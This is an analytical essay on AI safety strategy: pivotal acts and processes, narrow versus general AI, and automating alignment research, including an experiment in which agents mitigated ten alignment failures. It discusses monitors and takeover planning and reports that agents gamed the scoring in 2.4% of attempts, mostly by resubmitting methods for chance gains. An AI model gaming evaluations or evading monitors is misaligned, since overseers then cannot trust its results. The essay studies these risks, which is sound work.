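The developer has to specify the task before building the system, because the task determines which abilities the system needs and which dangerous knowledge it can do without. A company that builds the most capable general system it can and then looks for a use has lost the chance to leave out dangerous knowledge that the task doesn't require. It may also have little time to look, since the best-known proposal of this kind assumes that the first developers would have between three months and two years.

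### Pivotal acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls such a task a "pivotal act". Formally, the term means an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, but it usually refers to one that stops anyone from building an AI that kills everyone. In his debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that at best only a few groups would have AGI at first and could choose not to make it dangerously powerful. He said one of them would then have to use its AGI to prevent that disaster before others caught up.

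The definition is deliberately strict. Curing cancer would not qualify, because the danger from AI would remain. A system that only proves theorems would not qualify either, because although mathematics is useful in AI safety, the system would make only one small contribution among many. Copying fifty researchers' minds into computers and running them at 10,000 times normal speed would qualify. Each would do about 27 years of work in a day, and could study the safety problem for centuries before rivals caught up.

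A pivotal act does not have to be transformative in Karnofsky's sense, since stopping the development of dangerous AI could leave daily life much as it is. AI could also transform the economy without making anyone safer from later systems.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is burning all GPUs, the chips that train most large AI models, with self-replicating nanomachines. In *AGI ruin*, he says he doesn't advocate this and uses it as "a mild overestimate" of how powerful a system would have to be. The nanomachines would have to find chips all over the world without hurting anyone, which makes the task needlessly hard to do safely. He has an easier act in mind but won't name it, because he thinks every known pivotal act is politically unacceptable. Showing that the nanomachine plan is unrealistic doesn't refute him, but nobody else can check whether the easier act needs a general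 system.

Even the example is hard to specify. Readers pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of the work GPUs do, that chip designers could disguise new chips, and that many small computers could share a large job. What counts as success is also disputed. Yudkowsky said destroying every chip factory would not be pivotal, because people would rebuild them within a generation. One reader replied that if AI would otherwise kill everyone within six months to two years, a ten-year delay would give researchers 5 to 20 times as long to solve the problem.

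### Whether a narrow system could perform one

Yudkowsky claims that there are no "pivotal weak acts", acts that would protect the world but need only an AI too weak to be dangerous. He argues that if people could protect the world without powerful AI, they could do it now. Since they can't, they need a system that can work out things they can't, and they couldn't rely on weakness to keep such a system safe.

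One reader of the debate disagreed and sketched how people might build nanotechnology with "narrowish and dumb" AI. A program would learn to predict how groups of atoms behave. Engineers would arrange atoms on a screen, and the program would improve small parts, such as a motor or a logic gate, according to a simple formula. People would then build the first assembler, a tiny robotic arm, in a laboratory. The AI would need to know almost nothing about people or the wider world.

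Another reader answered that blueprints for such parts already exist and that the difficulty is assembling them. This reader expected that writing the plan out in detail would reveal more gaps. A third made a similar objection to Yudkowsky's own account, arguing that published experiments come from many laboratories with different equipment, so even a superintelligence would have to do a lot of new experimental work.

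People can fill some of these gaps by supplying experiments and labour, so not all of them require general intelligence from the AI. Others require judgement, such as deciding what to try when an assembly method fails, which people might not supply well or quickly enough. Settling whether the AI needs general intelligence would take a detailed plan that assigns each step to a person or a program, and neither side of this exchange wrote one. Soares argued that an AI service would be either too weak to matter or dangerously general. He reportedly agrees that a narrow route to world-saving nanotechnology should be the top priority if it exists, but doesn't expect it to.

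Ngo proposed a different narrow system, an AI trained only to prove theorems, which he thought could far exceed human mathematicians without having any goals in the real world. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He said that if proving one theorem slightly beyond human reach would somehow save the world, a system that had memorised a great many shallow patterns might manage it. He objected mainly because he doubted that any useful task was like that.

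He also thought that dangerous abilities would come along with useful ones, just as training a system to drive red cars well also makes it able to drive blue ones. The comparison is convincing for tasks that are nearly the same, but AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures without learning to write contracts. How far a system's abilities spread to dangerous tasks depends on what the chosen task has in common with them.

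Yudkowsky himself saw some value in restricting an AGI to one subject. He thought people would have better odds, though still poor ones, with an AGI that thinks only about nanotechnology than with several AIs that monitor one another, because the monitors would have to reason about minds and deception. He would add an alarm that goes off if the system starts thinking about minds. A reader asked how he knew that anyone could design the necessary technology without thinking about minds. The answer again depends on the task.

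### Pivotal processes

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) agrees that humanity needs a large change of course but objects to one institution or AI system trying to make that change alone. A laboratory that planned to burn everyone else's chips would frighten its rivals into racing to act first. It would also have to hire people willing to violate property rights and national borders, whom its own managers might come to fear.

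Critch proposes a "pivotal process" instead, in which many states and companies each carry out part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters disables equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. One country might design the emitters while others install them. He thinks this would be safer because the change would happen piece by piece, and easier because it would cause less alarm, though he doesn't claim humanity will manage it.

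In a comment, Yudkowsky asked what "way more secure" meant, who would control the emitters, and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. He said he had chosen to talk about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such acts are. A vague proposal can easily sound less frightening than it is. Another commenter suspected that an advanced AI could hack the monitoring software, which would have to be complex and frequently updated. Critch had deliberately set aside whether his example would be enough, so these criticisms don't refute his argument about institutions. They do show that a task still has to be specified when it is spread over many institutions.

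A pivotal process leaves more room for narrow AI, because no single system has to do everything. One program might search for security flaws and another might check chip designs, while governments negotiate. The specification would have to define who does each part and how much is enough.

A critic in *Pivotal acts means something specific* would drop the term "pivotal act", arguing that it replaces a messy problem with a tidy but even harder one, and that it encourages people to look for heroic actions when safety in complex systems mostly improves in other ways. The criticism has some force against the search for one decisive act, but a developer with limited staff still has to decide which tasks to build AI for.

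### The case for expecting mundane systems

In *Near-mode thinking on AI*, Olli Järviniemi describes how his expectations changed when he stopped reasoning about superintelligence in general and started working on practical problems, such as which tests to run on the next model. He learned one lesson from misjudging a prediction market that gave AI about a 25% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. He thought this was too high, but in 2024 a Google DeepMind system came within one point of gold, and the market rose to 70%.

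He had assumed that the feat required a stronger foundation model than any that existed, so the narrowness of DeepMind's system surprised him. He decided that he should have asked which methods DeepMind would use on the problem and how well they would work. He concluded that the first AI system to manage one feat will often not be the first to manage another.

He also came to think that superhuman ability can be mundane. A language model could become a better programmer than any person by knowing more, working faster and making fewer simple mistakes, while still being worse in some ways. So the first transformatively useful AI systems might behave in ordinary ways, though he still worries that later ones will be better in ways people can't understand.

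This weakens Yudkowsky's argument against pivotal weak acts. People may be unable to do a task because it would take too many hours of skilled work, even though they could understand every step. An AI that supplied those hours would make the task possible without needing any ideas a person couldn't have. Järviniemi doesn't identify a pivotal act of this kind, so his argument makes one easier to imagine but doesn't show that one exists.

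Mundane systems don't have to be narrow either. Järviniemi's sketch of how AI might speed up safety research used GPT-4, a general model. The model would read good papers, suggest 100 follow-up ideas and design experiments, and copies of it would run the experiments and write a report for a human. He expected this version to fail for dozens of reasons, but it persuaded him to take the idea seriously.

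One reader objected that the same method would speed up all AI research, and so would be neutral for safety at best. Another replied that much safety research needs only short, cheap experiments, so AI might speed it up more than other AI research.

### Alignment research as the target

Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as people intend. Ngo suggested in 2021 that an AI could perform a pivotal act just by doing this research faster than humans do. Yudkowsky thought this was a worse choice than nanotechnology, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

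Of the tasks proposed as targets, developers now seem to pursue alignment research most actively. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether models that help develop their successors can also help align them, and how people will oversee models smarter than themselves. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces specified safety failures with little human help. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that AI agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

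Some results in alignment research are much easier to check than others. Researchers can measure whether a new training method makes a model less likely to help with harmful requests. It is much harder to tell whether someone has found a reliable way to oversee a system smarter than its overseers, or to discover what a model knows but doesn't reveal. Work on the basic concepts may have no agreed test. Chen and colleagues, whose experiment is described next, cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that using AIs to research such problems can be dangerous because flawed human judgement lets errors through.

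*Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests using the easier work to help with the harder. AI could run large numbers of experiments on methods for evaluating research, and people could then use the best methods to judge less testable work. The essay adds that this is more complicated if the AI might be scheming, meaning that it only pretends to share its developers' aims.

### Ten failures that AI could reduce

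*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI on the more easily checked part. It covered ten common failures, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and inventing claims that a source doesn't support. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on small language models, and shared the results.

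The agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, the experiment measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score a method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score)/(1 − original score).

A model that went from 0.5 to 0.8, for example, would have closed 60% of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks but none of it on a third scored zero. This made it harder to succeed by exploiting one test. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

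For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and reduced almost all the failures in longer simulated conversations. But mitigating a failure didn't always solve it. In two comparisons involving mistaken user beliefs, the full system closed about 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human method. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

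Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The human group also may not have included the strongest researchers. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. If 150 equally good methods had normally distributed errors in their scores, the highest score would on average be more than 2.5 standard deviations too high. The result is good evidence that AI can search through many methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour per agent, but weaker evidence that its ideas are better than people's.

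### What made the ten tasks specifiable

Other researchers had already named the ten failures and built public benchmarks for them. Chen and colleagues then chose and validated the tests, set the budget and decided which side effects were unacceptable. People made most of the judgements before the agents started.

The first version of the work, titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, contrasted an "objective benchmark" with a fallible human judge. The later title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, and the text refers to evaluations that people specified in advance. The later wording is better because people can also make mistakes when they design a benchmark.

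| Part of the specification | What the experiment fixed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour to change | Ten known failures | Failures that are new, or too rare to measure |
| Evidence of success | Several benchmarks, a hidden benchmark and simulated conversations | Whether the improvement holds in real use and after much more training |
| Side effects | Tests of three general abilities | Harm to abilities that nobody tested |
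| Time and computing | About 30 minutes of training on one GPU per method | Failures that appear only when AI works for days |
| Honest research | Checks on the code, and hidden test data | Agents that try hard to evade the checks |

New failures are the most basic problem because they have no benchmark, and without one the agents have nothing to improve. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which failures the next generation of AI will have, and building tools that turn a few examples of a new failure into a test. Both would automate part of the specification, and people would have to check that part too.

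The time limit also affects the argument that AI will speed up safety research more than other AI research. Half-hour experiments support that argument, but if the worst failures appear only over days of work, testing a fix will take much longer. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment might then improve more slowly than capability.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but they note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

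Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* also reports a trial closer to the intended use, in which Claude Sonnet 5 helped align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best method, which used only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% on a simulated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet had been optimising for that same kind of audit, and the audit covered only the ten failures. The paper cautions that such audits are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour.

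### Choosing narrow systems over general ones

Some people would go further and build only narrow systems for the chosen task. A commenter on the 2021 debate suggested hiding enough about human biology and the physical world that the AI couldn't plan a takeover, and using only solutions that people could verify. A system with bad aims would then know less about how to pursue them. The approach suits tasks such as finding a proof or designing a part, where people can check the answer without trusting the system.

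It suits alignment research less well. An AI that studies deception has to know something about it, and an AI that improves training methods learns how AI systems work. Chen and colleagues ran their agents on a general model and limited what the agents could do. Limiting the assignment this way is easier than training a capable researcher that knows little about the world, but the underlying model keeps all its other abilities.

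The main objection to building only narrow systems is competition. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI ruin* that a sponge is very safe too, but building one doesn't stop another developer from destroying the world six months later. He expects five other developers to have that ability within two years of the first. Companies also have a commercial reason to build general models, because they can sell one model for many kinds of work. A company that builds only narrow systems may therefore give up income and influence without making general AI any less likely.

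The objection is strong against a company that restricts only itself, but weaker if the narrow system's task protects people from other developers' AI, as better computer security might. Alignment research could help in the same way if its results were cheap enough for less careful developers to adopt. Anthropic has released the software behind Chen and colleagues' experiment so that others can use it on their own models. This could help developers who neglect safety because of the cost, but not those who don't want to use the software.

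The objection would also be much weaker if governments restricted general systems everywhere while allowing narrow ones. Such an agreement would need a way to detect violations and a definition of "narrow" that developers couldn't easily exploit. Even familiar systems would be difficult to classify, such as AlphaFold 3, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as general-purpose AI.
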